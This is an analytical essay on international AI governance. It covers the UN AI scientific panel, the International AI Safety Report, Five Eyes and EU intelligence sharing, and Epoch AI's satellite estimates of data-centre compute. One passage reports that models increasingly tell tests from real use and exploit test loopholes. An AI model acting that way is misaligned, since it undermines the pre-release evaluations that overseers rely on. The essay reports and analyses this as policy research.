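The Assembly met to appoint the members on 12 February 2026, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. The European Union welcomed the panel in a statement that Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined, so the United States was at odds with many of its closest allies.

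The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty. She called the panel and the associated Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition in this century.

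The panel can neither regulate nor recommend regulation, so this part of the objection fits it poorly. The objection applies better to the Dialogue, an annual meeting of governments and others, because the co-chairs of its 2027 session are to seek agreement among governments on priorities for international AI governance. The United States may also have a strategic reason to dislike a purely scientific panel. Other countries could use any account it gives of who controls AI to argue for a share of that control, and 117 states have endorsed that account in advance, at least in the limited sense that they chose its writers.

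### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May, according to a United Nations transcript. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The findings cover seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
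- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual wellbeing and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel found that leading companies have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that the companies define those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

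The panel made no policy recommendations. At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, since the United States had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models the night before. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and interfere with its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said leaving them out made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Another reporter objected that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had explained the science for decades without enough effect. Bengio replied that the UN had given the Global Dialogue the job of seeking agreement on policy, and pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries.

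In practice, evidence and advice are less clearly separated. The United Nations panel called a UN-based forum for developers, scientists and governments "one promising option". It also wrote that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help countries pool computing power, data and talent.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government, with support from 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a review of the science on risks from advanced AI and made Bengio its chair. An interim version followed in May 2024. The first full edition came out in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the second in February 2026.

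More than 30 people write the report, many of them from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to senior scientists, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also goes to an advisory panel with one nominee each from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The nominees may give technical feedback, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the writing team as having full discretion over the content. A government can therefore point out an error or argue for a different emphasis, but it cannot delete a sentence or delay publication by withholding approval. In 2024 the Irish nominee found the tone of the interim version too negative and had to settle for a short published dissent.

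Britain has more influence over whether the report continues than over what it says. It commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, but the United States, which had backed the previous edition, did not.

The 2026 edition covers only general-purpose AI and "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. These include cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and effects on jobs. The edition drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. One of its main findings is that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

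### What the scientists cannot see

Neither group can require a company or a government to provide data. The General Assembly told the UN panel to analyse existing research and gave it no right to request anything else. The interim International AI Safety Report used only published sources and had no way to include classified or proprietary material. Both groups depend on the US government to release results from classified American testing.

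The UN panel cited six documents to support its statements about the thresholds at which companies hold back models. Companies wrote all six, including Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview. The panel could report that nobody outside the companies had verified the thresholds, but it had no means of verifying them itself.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, developers describe the risks they test for and the precautions they will take as models become more capable. For a country that uses foreign models and has no testers of its own, such promises may be the main protection available. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues found too little incident reporting and monitoring to show how well current practices reduce risk, or how consistently companies apply them. Developers presumably know at least how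 often their own safeguards have failed. A body that could require them to report such failures in a common format could start to compare them.

Other gaps have more than one cause. The UN panel could not reach a clear conclusion about AI's effect on employment. One study found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Bengio explained that such studies take a year or two, and the technology changes in the meantime. A right to demand data would not remove that delay entirely. But Ressa pointed out that only the developers can see how their systems behave in real use. If official statisticians had access to usage data, with privacy protections, they could measure some effects that economists now have to forecast.

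### The case for two reports

In August 2024, before either body had its present form, Pouget and Dennis argued in a Carnegie Endowment paper that a single report could not serve every purpose. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped produce, but involving them slows the work and may weaken the conclusions. Many countries care more about access to AI than about catastrophic risks, so a report that covers only those risks will not hold their attention. Covering more subjects, however, leaves less room for technical depth. A report that relies only on peer-reviewed research will also miss much of what is known about the newest models.

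They therefore proposed a broad UN report that governments would help to write, and a narrow technical report by independent scientists. They modeled the UN report on the IPCC, where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line and a full cycle takes five to seven years. The table compares the proposal with what exists.

| | Proposed UN report | UN panel | Proposed technical report | *International AI Safety Report* |
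|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Many risks and benefits | Many risks and benefits, non-military | Risks of advanced AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Role of governments | Write and approve it with scientists | Give views at meetings with the co-chairs | Very limited, such as endorsing the questions | Comment on drafts through nominees |
| Frequency | Every few years | Every year | At least every year | Every year so far |
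| Host | UN | UN | A permanent international host | British institute and Mila |

The division by subject is much as Pouget and Dennis suggested, but the UN did almost the opposite of what they suggested on the role of governments. Its panel is closer to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists receive data and comments from governments but do not need their approval. Pouget and Dennis thought this lighter model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and AI is tied to economic and security interests. They warned that a UN process led by scientists might dilute the content on AI risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving member states.

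The first of these fears has not come true so far. Critics have complained that the preliminary report gives too much space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk. The second is harder to judge. Governments chose the members by a large majority but have not committed themselves to any of the findings, which they can ignore more easily than a text they approved line by line. But line-by-line approval would have let an American delegation that opposed the whole panel contest each sentence. It would also have been far too slow, whereas the panel could discuss Mythos less than three months after Anthropic announced it. For a subject that changes this fast, the UN's choice looks better than the one Pouget and Dennis recommended.

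Pouget and Dennis's advice to keep the two reports distinct has proved harder to follow. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and two more panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. The panel also cited the report for some of its own central points, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Sharing experts saves time, and Pouget and Dennis recommended some sharing. But agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had reached the same conclusions.

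The technical report also still lacks the permanent host they wanted for it. They considered the network of AI security institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, and found drawbacks in each. The institutes' network excluded most of the world, for example, and the council had less secure funding. A future British government could end the present arrangement by withdrawing its support.

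### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel was asking the public to take its independence on trust. Dignum had herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

Part of their complaint concerns money and personal interests. The panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. It did not publish the amounts or any conditions. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish these declarations. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts'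 declarations in a searchable database. Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. Publishing the declarations would cost little and would let outsiders judge for themselves.

They also object that the panel smoothed over disagreement, although documenting disagreement is part of its mandate. Ressa's account of the drafting supports this objection. She described the report as the minimum that all 40 members agreed on, and said the most contested findings took the most negotiation. A note in the report describes only a broad consensus, and members are not expected to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from either description which findings were in dispute. A government deciding how much to spend on biological defences, for example, would learn more from two competing estimates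 and the reasons for each than from a sentence everyone could accept.

The hardest criticism to answer is about the panel's evidence. The panel warned that developers largely design the tests of their own models, yet Tucker and colleagues found that it relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them to describe what AI can do. The panel could explain more clearly how it weighs such sources, but it could not replace them without access to the models or to independent test results.

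Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods and records of its discussions, to have pooled funding that no single donor controls, and to be more firmly separated from the secretariat, which the UN's digital office coordinates. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to that office. However, the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance.

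The panel does not appear to have replied publicly. Bengio's earlier argument for keeping science separate from policy partly addresses the worry about governments, but not the questions about donors, members' interests or evidence from companies.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, makes a different objection. The panel describes how a few companies control AI but also favours its rapid spread, which would bring those companies more customers. A country could build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models. McNeil wants the UN to consider reforms that would redistribute control. The panel cannot prescribe such reforms under its mandate, but it could compare how much independence countries have gained from different kinds of investment.

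### What smaller governments gained in Geneva

After the Assembly's vote in February, Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing", regardless of their technological capacity (The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*). The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was an early test of that promise.

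All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. This was a change, since the UN's trade and development body had found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Tanner and colleagues summarised a later meeting at which several participants saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape these discussions.

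Those governments also arrived with a free assessment that neither the United States nor China had written. A small delegation could use it to check a company's claims or support a request for funding. It could also question the scientists, because the co-chairs may meet the General Assembly up to twice a year. Bengio said that at their meeting in June, member states asked many questions about the concentration of power and their own sovereignty. Without these meetings, a ministry with no AI researchers would struggle to get such answers from people who do not work for a developer or a foreign government.

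Participants disagreed about how much this achieved. Some found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI before then unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues.

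The Dialogue gave no country access to a restricted model, unpublished test results or more computing power. Participants noted that even specialists know little about how the leading developers manage risk beyond what those companies publish. Governments without research capacity therefore narrowed the gap with other readers of public evidence, but their gap with governments that can see inside the companies stayed about the same.

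In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the panel with the international network of AI security institutes, which test models, so that they can work out together what to measure and how. The panel would gain practical expertise, and countries outside the network would gain some influence over its methods. However, to learn more about restricted models, the panel would need individual institutes to share unpublished results, and the British institute's experience in September 2026 suggests that the US government might object.

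## Intelligence shared within a closed group: Five Eyes and the European Union

The scientists who assess AI for the UN work from published evidence. Intelligence services also have secrets, which they normally share only with a few trusted partners. The closest such group is Five Eyes, whose members are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union has a looser arrangement among its 27 members, with a small analysis centre in Brussels called the EU Intelligence and Situation Centre (INTCEN).

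### How Five Eyes divides the work

Five Eyes grew out of British and American cooperation in the Second World War. It still centres on signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The members divide much of the world between them. Australia, for example, monitors communications in South and East Asia, while New Zealand covers the South Pacific and Southeast Asia. An Australian defence study cited by Byman found that the United States relies on Australia for all signals intelligence in Australia's main area. Because the members are spread around the globe, staff in one country can pass an urgent task to staff in another at the end of the day.

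The Five Eyes members exchange intercepts, collection methods and finished assessments. They post officers to one another's agencies, run many facilities jointly and have reportedly agreed not to spy on each other. According to a senior British intelligence official, readers in London and Washington seldom know which of the two countries produced a given piece of signals intelligence.

The contributions are very unequal. According to a 2017 report, 90% of the intelligence Australia received through the alliance came from the United States. Relying on a larger partner can leave lasting gaps in a country's own capabilities. During the Second World War, Australia concentrated on analysing patterns in Japanese radio traffic and left tasks such as codebreaking to the Americans. When the United States temporarily pulled back from the Pacific after the war, Australia had little ability to do those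 tasks itself.

The smaller members still have some influence, because the United States has come to depend on them for particular regions. One American official told Byman that a decision on Indonesia would never be made without Australian input. Australia owes that influence largely to geography and regional expertise, which count for much less in AI. American companies hold most of the information that the other members want, and a listening station in Australia has no particular advantage in collecting it.

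### The June 2026 warning

The heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) on 22 June 2026. Two of the agencies were American, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the other four countries had one each. The agency heads wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", and they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence.

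The agencies told company boards and executives to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access controls and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. They also urged defenders to use AI to find weaknesses and respond to attacks.

The three-page statement gave the public almost no evidence. It named no model and described no incident or test result. Satter (2026), in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns*, called it "light on details". Readers could not tell whether the estimate of "months" was based on secret intelligence, briefings by developers or published tests. Britain's AI Security Institute had given outsiders much more to examine in April, when it published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview. The agencies may have had good reasons for leaving evidence out, but governments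 outside the alliance had to trust the estimate without seeing the basis for it.

Officials said more in private, telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. Axios reported that both countries had narrowed the American lead sooner than intelligence agencies expected. It cited as an example Tokyo company Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, which switches between publicly available models. Sakana says Fugu Ultra can match Mythos this way without the risk of export controls.

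The other members of Five Eyes faced that risk too. When the agencies published their warning, the US export directive covering Anthropic's newest models was still in force, so the other four governments were urging their companies to defend themselves with AI while the United States restricted some of the best tools for doing so.

The statement announced no joint follow-up. The closest thing to one was the August meeting of the five countries' interior and security ministers in Sydney. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), the ministers committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models" and compared lessons from national exercises that simulated AI emergencies. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might require extra government scrutiny. That discussion could lead to a common threshold for testing,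 but the ministers published no list of these characteristics.

The Australian host, Tony Burke, told reporters that the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from two and a half years to about 10 hours. In the *Transcript* (Burke, 2026), he gives no source for the figure and says there will always be limits on what a minister can disclose about security talks.

### INTCEN and the resistance to an EU intelligence service

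INTCEN is part of the EU's diplomatic service, under the foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas. Its staff include EU officials and analysts seconded from national intelligence and security services. They write assessments for EU leaders and member governments. INTCEN has no spies and intercepts no communications, so it relies on public sources, reports from EU delegations abroad, images from the EU Satellite Centre and whatever national services choose to send.

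The EU treaties make those contributions voluntary, so INTCEN can request reports but not require them. One provision leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. Another lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. INTCEN can circulate its assessments to officials with the right clearance, but it needs a national service's consent to pass that service's material to a country outside the EU.

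Small members gain the most from this arrangement. Malta, for instance, can read an assessment that draws on French or German reporting it could not have collected itself. How much it learns depends on what the larger services choose to share, and they have reasons to hold back. UNITED24 Media's *Europe's New Spy Hub* describes France as cautious about releasing sensitive material and says pro-Russian governments, such as Hungary's at the time, further complicate sharing.

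Proposals for a stronger EU intelligence body go back decades. Austria called for an EU intelligence agency in 2004, but larger members rejected the idea. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö recommended a full EU service for intelligence cooperation. Finabel (2025), a European military research organisation, went further and proposed an independent agency that would still accept national contributions. It expected this agency to improve both decision-making and defences against foreign spies.

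In November 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, planned a more modest body, a small unit inside the Commission with officers seconded from national agencies. It would run no field operations, according to iHLS's *European Commission Moves to Strengthen Joint Intelligence Capabilities*. The Commission hoped to combine its own information with that of national services. "In intelligence, you need to give something to get something," one person familiar with the plan said in The Irish Times' *EU to set up new intelligence unit under Ursula von der Leyen* (2025). Senior officials in the diplomatic service opposed the unit because they feared it would duplicate INTCEN and threaten its future.

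In June 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The European Union Is Strengthening Its Intelligence Capabilities* (2026) reported that EU diplomats drafting a new security strategy were considering a different approach, a larger coordinating role for INTCEN itself. Politico's *EU plans to expand INTCEN intelligence hub face backlash from member states* reported that national capitals and some within the diplomatic service resisted this plan too, and that the EU scaled it back.

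The treaties are only part of the explanation. The European Conservative's *Von der Leyen's "Intelligence Cell"* reports that Germany's far-right AfD party argued that von der Leyen's unit would break EU law. That objection is strong against an agency that spies or compels states to share intelligence, but weaker against a unit that analyses what they volunteer. Incentives probably matter more. The states with the best intelligence services would contribute the most and learn the least. They can already trade secrets with partners they choose, and the states that would benefit most from sharing have little to offer them.

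### One report, from the collector to a minister

Under originator control, a recipient needs the supplier's consent to pass intelligence on. This rule matters most when a report must cross several borders. No country has belonged to both Five Eyes and the EU since Britain left the EU in 2020, so a Five Eyes secret can reach INTCEN only if a member releases it to someone outside the alliance.

Imagine that the NSA intercepts messages in which criminals discuss using an AI model to attack software that controls power grids. Spain's energy minister needs to know, because Spanish grid operators use that software. If the report travels through Germany and INTCEN, it can stop or lose its useful detail at six points:

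1. An NSA analyst chooses the marking. If the analyst picks NOFORN, no foreigner may see the report.
2. A disclosure officer decides whether Germany may have it. Corbett and Danoy (2022), in *Beyond NOFORN*, explain that American rules allow release only if it fits US policy and brings the United States an identifiable benefit. Agencies should generally answer routine requests within seven working days, by which time an attack could be over.
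3. The NSA may release only a shortened version that hides the source. If the name of the software would reveal how the NSA got the messages, that goes too.
4. German intelligence needs American consent to send the report to INTCEN. It may decide not to ask, especially if it does not trust every government that reads INTCEN's work.
5. INTCEN's analysts can use the report only on the terms that came with it. A specific warning may shrink to a sentence about growing threats to energy supplies.
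6. In Madrid, the officials who receive INTCEN's assessment decide who else should see it. The minister might read it, while the engineers who would have to repair the software might lack the clearance.

Even if everyone in this chain acts in good faith, and each decision protects a source or a relationship, the minister may learn too little or learn it too late. The United States could also send the warning straight to Madrid, and governments do move faster when they want to. Corbett and Danoy cite the surge in sharing after the September 2001 attacks and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine as proof that the restrictions are "self-imposed and malleable".

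A state that controls whether its partners can pass on the intelligence it supplies also has power over relations between those partners. Japan and South Korea historically shared relevant intelligence with each other only through Washington. In 2016 they agreed to exchange information on North Korea's military and nuclear activities directly, although Byman considers the agreement's future uncertain.

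### How the United States used Ukraine's dependence in March 2025

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine came to rely on American intelligence to warn of missile attacks and find targets. On 28 February 2025 President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in front of reporters at the White House. Trump paused military aid on 3 March. Two days later CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing as well. The US government also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it supplied through an American programme.

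On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to resume intelligence sharing immediately. Because the United States had also paused weapons deliveries, it is unclear how much the loss of intelligence contributed to Ukraine's concession. The military effect of the intelligence pause is also uncertain. Ukraine lost most of the land it held in Russia's Kursk region that month, but its supply lines there were already under heavy attack.

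Intelligence is well suited to this kind of pressure. A supplier can cut it off or restore it within hours, with little harm to itself, while the recipient needs years to build satellites or recruit sources. Other suppliers can fill part of the gap, but only with material they control. France continued to share its own intelligence with Ukraine, but its defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said the position was more complicated for Britain because of its intelligence ties with the United States.

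Belonging to a closed group reduces this risk but does not remove it. In 1985 the United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand, a member of Five Eyes, after New Zealand refused a visit by an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons. The dispute was about ship visits, not New Zealand's reliability as an intelligence partner.

The EU made its plans of November 2025 partly because it feared losing American support, according to iHLS. A new unit in Brussels would help Europeans combine what they already know, but it would not replace American satellites.

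### Trust inside the club and distance from everyone else

Decades of joint work have let Five Eyes members test one another's security, so they share secrets with each other that no state would give to a UN panel. Britain and the United States at first kept signals intelligence from much of Australia's cabinet because they considered Australian procedures lax. The alliance later survived serious breaches, including Edward Snowden's leak of classified American files in 2013. A new AI body could not expect that much trust in its first years, which is a good reason to begin with a small group.

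Closed groups avoid the long negotiations of a large organisation, but paperwork and computer systems can still slow them down. One Five Eyes official told Byman that countries can agree to share intelligence without having systems that can share it. An official complained to Corbett and Danoy that bureaucracy had delayed a secure Five Eyes room in the Pentagon, even while the war in Ukraine required constant contact with allied capitals.

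Sharing intelligence only within a closed group leaves outsiders further behind, because the members are already among the best-informed governments. Chatham House finds that most decision-makers lack the data, tools and networks to prepare for an AI-related cyber crisis, except for the few with access to the most powerful models. Members may suffer too, since an attack on an unprepared country can spread through shared software and suppliers. Exclusion also damages trust among partners. Another of Corbett and Danoy's interviewees described coalitions of "haves and have nots" in which people learned of meetings they had not been invited to.

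The largest member can also change the terms for everyone else. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the British institute's partnership with the US government as built on Britain's place in Five Eyes. The White House still interrupted the institute's early access to new models in 2026. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Britain regained access in October because the administration reversed its decision. The US government could interrupt that access again.

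A closed group like Five Eyes therefore protects secrets well but does little to reduce the advantage of the state that holds most of them. It can narrow the gap between the United States and four close allies, but it also puts those allies further ahead of other middle powers.

### What an AI club would need

An AI club would need security-cleared staff who can run a frontier model, design an attack test and read the logs. Officers who translate intercepts or follow Russian politics cannot easily take on this work. Britain's AI Security Institute and the NSA already have people who test frontier models, and the smaller members could borrow some of these staff or train more of their own. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. They are also exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the UK Cabinet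 Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

The specialists would need models to test. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI began briefing Five Eyes members to vet them for access to its restricted model GPT-5.4-Cyber. Membership of the alliance evidently helped them to be considered early, but the company decided whom to consider. A club's access would be more secure if it had a written right that bound both the developers and the US government. The EU can at least cite its law on model evaluations to developers, whereas INTCEN has no comparable claim on national secrets.

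Developers also know things that no outside test would reveal, such as who has tried to misuse their models. A proposal in War on the Rocks would bring American agencies and AI companies together in an AI Threat Fusion Center to share data and analyse threats. Allies would benefit only if their own officers worked there or the centre had to send them its warnings.

The membership of Five Eyes is poorly suited to AI because it excludes Taiwan, which makes almost all the leading chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines needed to produce them. Both could help track where computing power goes. A group that included them would have more to exchange, but secrets could leak from more places. Researchers at the Hoover Institution proposed in 2024 that the United States build overlapping circles of cooperation on AI security, which would let it share intelligence on some subjects more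 widely than on others.

Originator control would need an exception for emergencies. Members could agree in advance that any warning of a serious software flaw must reach all of them within hours, with enough detail to repair the flaw but nothing about the source of the warning. A 2023 American bill for a Five Eyes working group on military AI, described in DefenseScoop's *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence* (2023), would have let each country control the technical data it produced in joint projects. Such a rule would protect Australian or Canadian work from American export law, but it would also let the United States withhold its own results.

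## Public monitoring by non-governmental groups: Epoch AI and INTAiC

A government outside the intelligence clubs can learn a good deal about AI from material that anyone can buy or look up. Epoch AI uses satellite images and public records to estimate how much computing power individual data centres hold. In July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, launched the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) to pool evidence of how attackers use AI. Epoch AI does not rely on any state's secrets, so no state can use originator control to stop it publishing, but neither group can compel anyone to answer its questions.

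### How Epoch AI estimates a data centre's capacity

AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment for removing it usually extends onto the roof or the ground outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers get from that equipment to a number of chips:

1. They find the site through news reports, company announcements and other databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.
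2. They buy sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and count the cooling units and fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products turns the number and size of the fans into an amount of heat removed.
3. They divide that amount by a factor that allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The result is the IT power, meaning the electricity that the computers can draw.
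4. They compare the result with documents. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, for example, and the permits give the number and power of the generators.
5. If they do not know which chips the site uses, they infer them from estimates of what its owner has bought, usually assuming that chips enter service about three months after sale. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and other computing equipment.

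Images of a Google data centre in Omaha show seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists how much water the towers can handle, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Other estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's figure. Where Epoch AI could check its estimates against other evidence, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those reference cases, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger.

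Epoch AI also reports that its researchers mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not detail how to analyse the images. Outsiders may therefore struggle to catch such mistakes.

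Many sites are missing from Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Small data centres attract little news coverage, and some of Amazon's buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones. They excluded the northern zone because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

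Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured ghost images of the fans, which indicate that they are turning. Cottier and Bye expected the fourth building to start by December. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also allows for empty space, because about 76% of server racks in the area are reportedly in use. That reduces the 286 megawatts to about 216, of which the three buildings that appear to be running account for 170.

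Cottier and Bye estimated that these three buildings contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together the chips equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 7% of its capacity. If the Colossus 2 figure is right, Horinger's confidence interval gives a range of about 3% to 13%, which leaves little doubt that Horinger is far smaller.

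The ratio also goes out of date quickly. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's ratio to 5.5%. Horinger's fourth building would raise it back to about 7%. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a government using last year's comparison could be badly wrong.

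Epoch AI had better evidence for its Colossus 2 estimate than for its Horinger one. SpaceX stated the number of chips and their power in a securities filing, and Epoch AI also had drone images. At Horinger, Epoch AI had to infer the number of chips from cooling equipment, reported occupancy and estimated sales. Public monitoring therefore reveals more about countries that require companies to disclose a lot. Chinese analysts can also read SpaceX's filing, and they probably learn more about American data centres this way than Americans learn about Chinese ones.

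Epoch AI also depends on companies such as Vantor and Airbus for its sharpest images. A government could restrict sales to researchers, much as the United States cut off Ukraine's access to some images in 2025. France proposed an international satellite agency in 1978 to reduce this kind of dependence.

### From electricity to a training run: an illustration

Governments care about a data centre's power mainly because of what it allows a developer to train. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform:

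operations = (total power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds

A data centre with 1 gigawatt of IT power, all devoted to one training run, could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. This estimate assumes chips like Nvidia's H100, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and needing 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment. The site would hold about 700,000 of these chips, running at 35% of their top speed. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

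Colossus 2, a more current example, has roughly 440,000 Nvidia chips that use 946 megawatts, or about 2.15 kilowatts each. Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A gigawatt would power only 465,000 of these chips, but in 90 days they would perform 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than three times the older figure. About a factor of two comes from counting 8-bit operations, which are less precise than the 16-bit operations used for the older figure. Newer hardware accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7.

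The table shows what happens when one assumption in the updated example changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Chips at the site | Operations in the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 465,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ |
| True power is lower by a factor of 1.4 | 332,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |
| True power is higher by a factor of 1.4 | 651,000 | 8.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Huawei chips, in the mix estimated at Horinger | 665,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
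| Chips achieve 25% of top speed | 465,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Chips achieve 50% of top speed | 465,000 | 9.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Run lasts 30 days | 465,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Run lasts 180 days | 465,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Half the chips do other work | 465,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |

Errors can also compound. With the Nvidia chips, combining the low values for power, speed and duration gives 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations, while combining the high values gives 2.5 × 10²⁸, about 23 times as many. Satellite images help mainly with estimating the power. The developer knows the speed achieved and the length of the run, but an outsider has to guess them.

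### What happens inside the building

The illustration assumes that the chips are training a model. They might instead be answering users' questions or running many small experiments, and the cooling towers would look much the same. It can also be unclear who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists a site where Anthropic uses chips that SpaceX's AI business owns. That agreement is public, but many others are secret.

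A state that wanted to hide a large training run could make monitoring much harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that developers may be able to divide one run among many smaller data centres. They also think power use would be a poor guide to what chips are doing when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive inspectors. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Epoch AI's method is better suited to companies that build openly.

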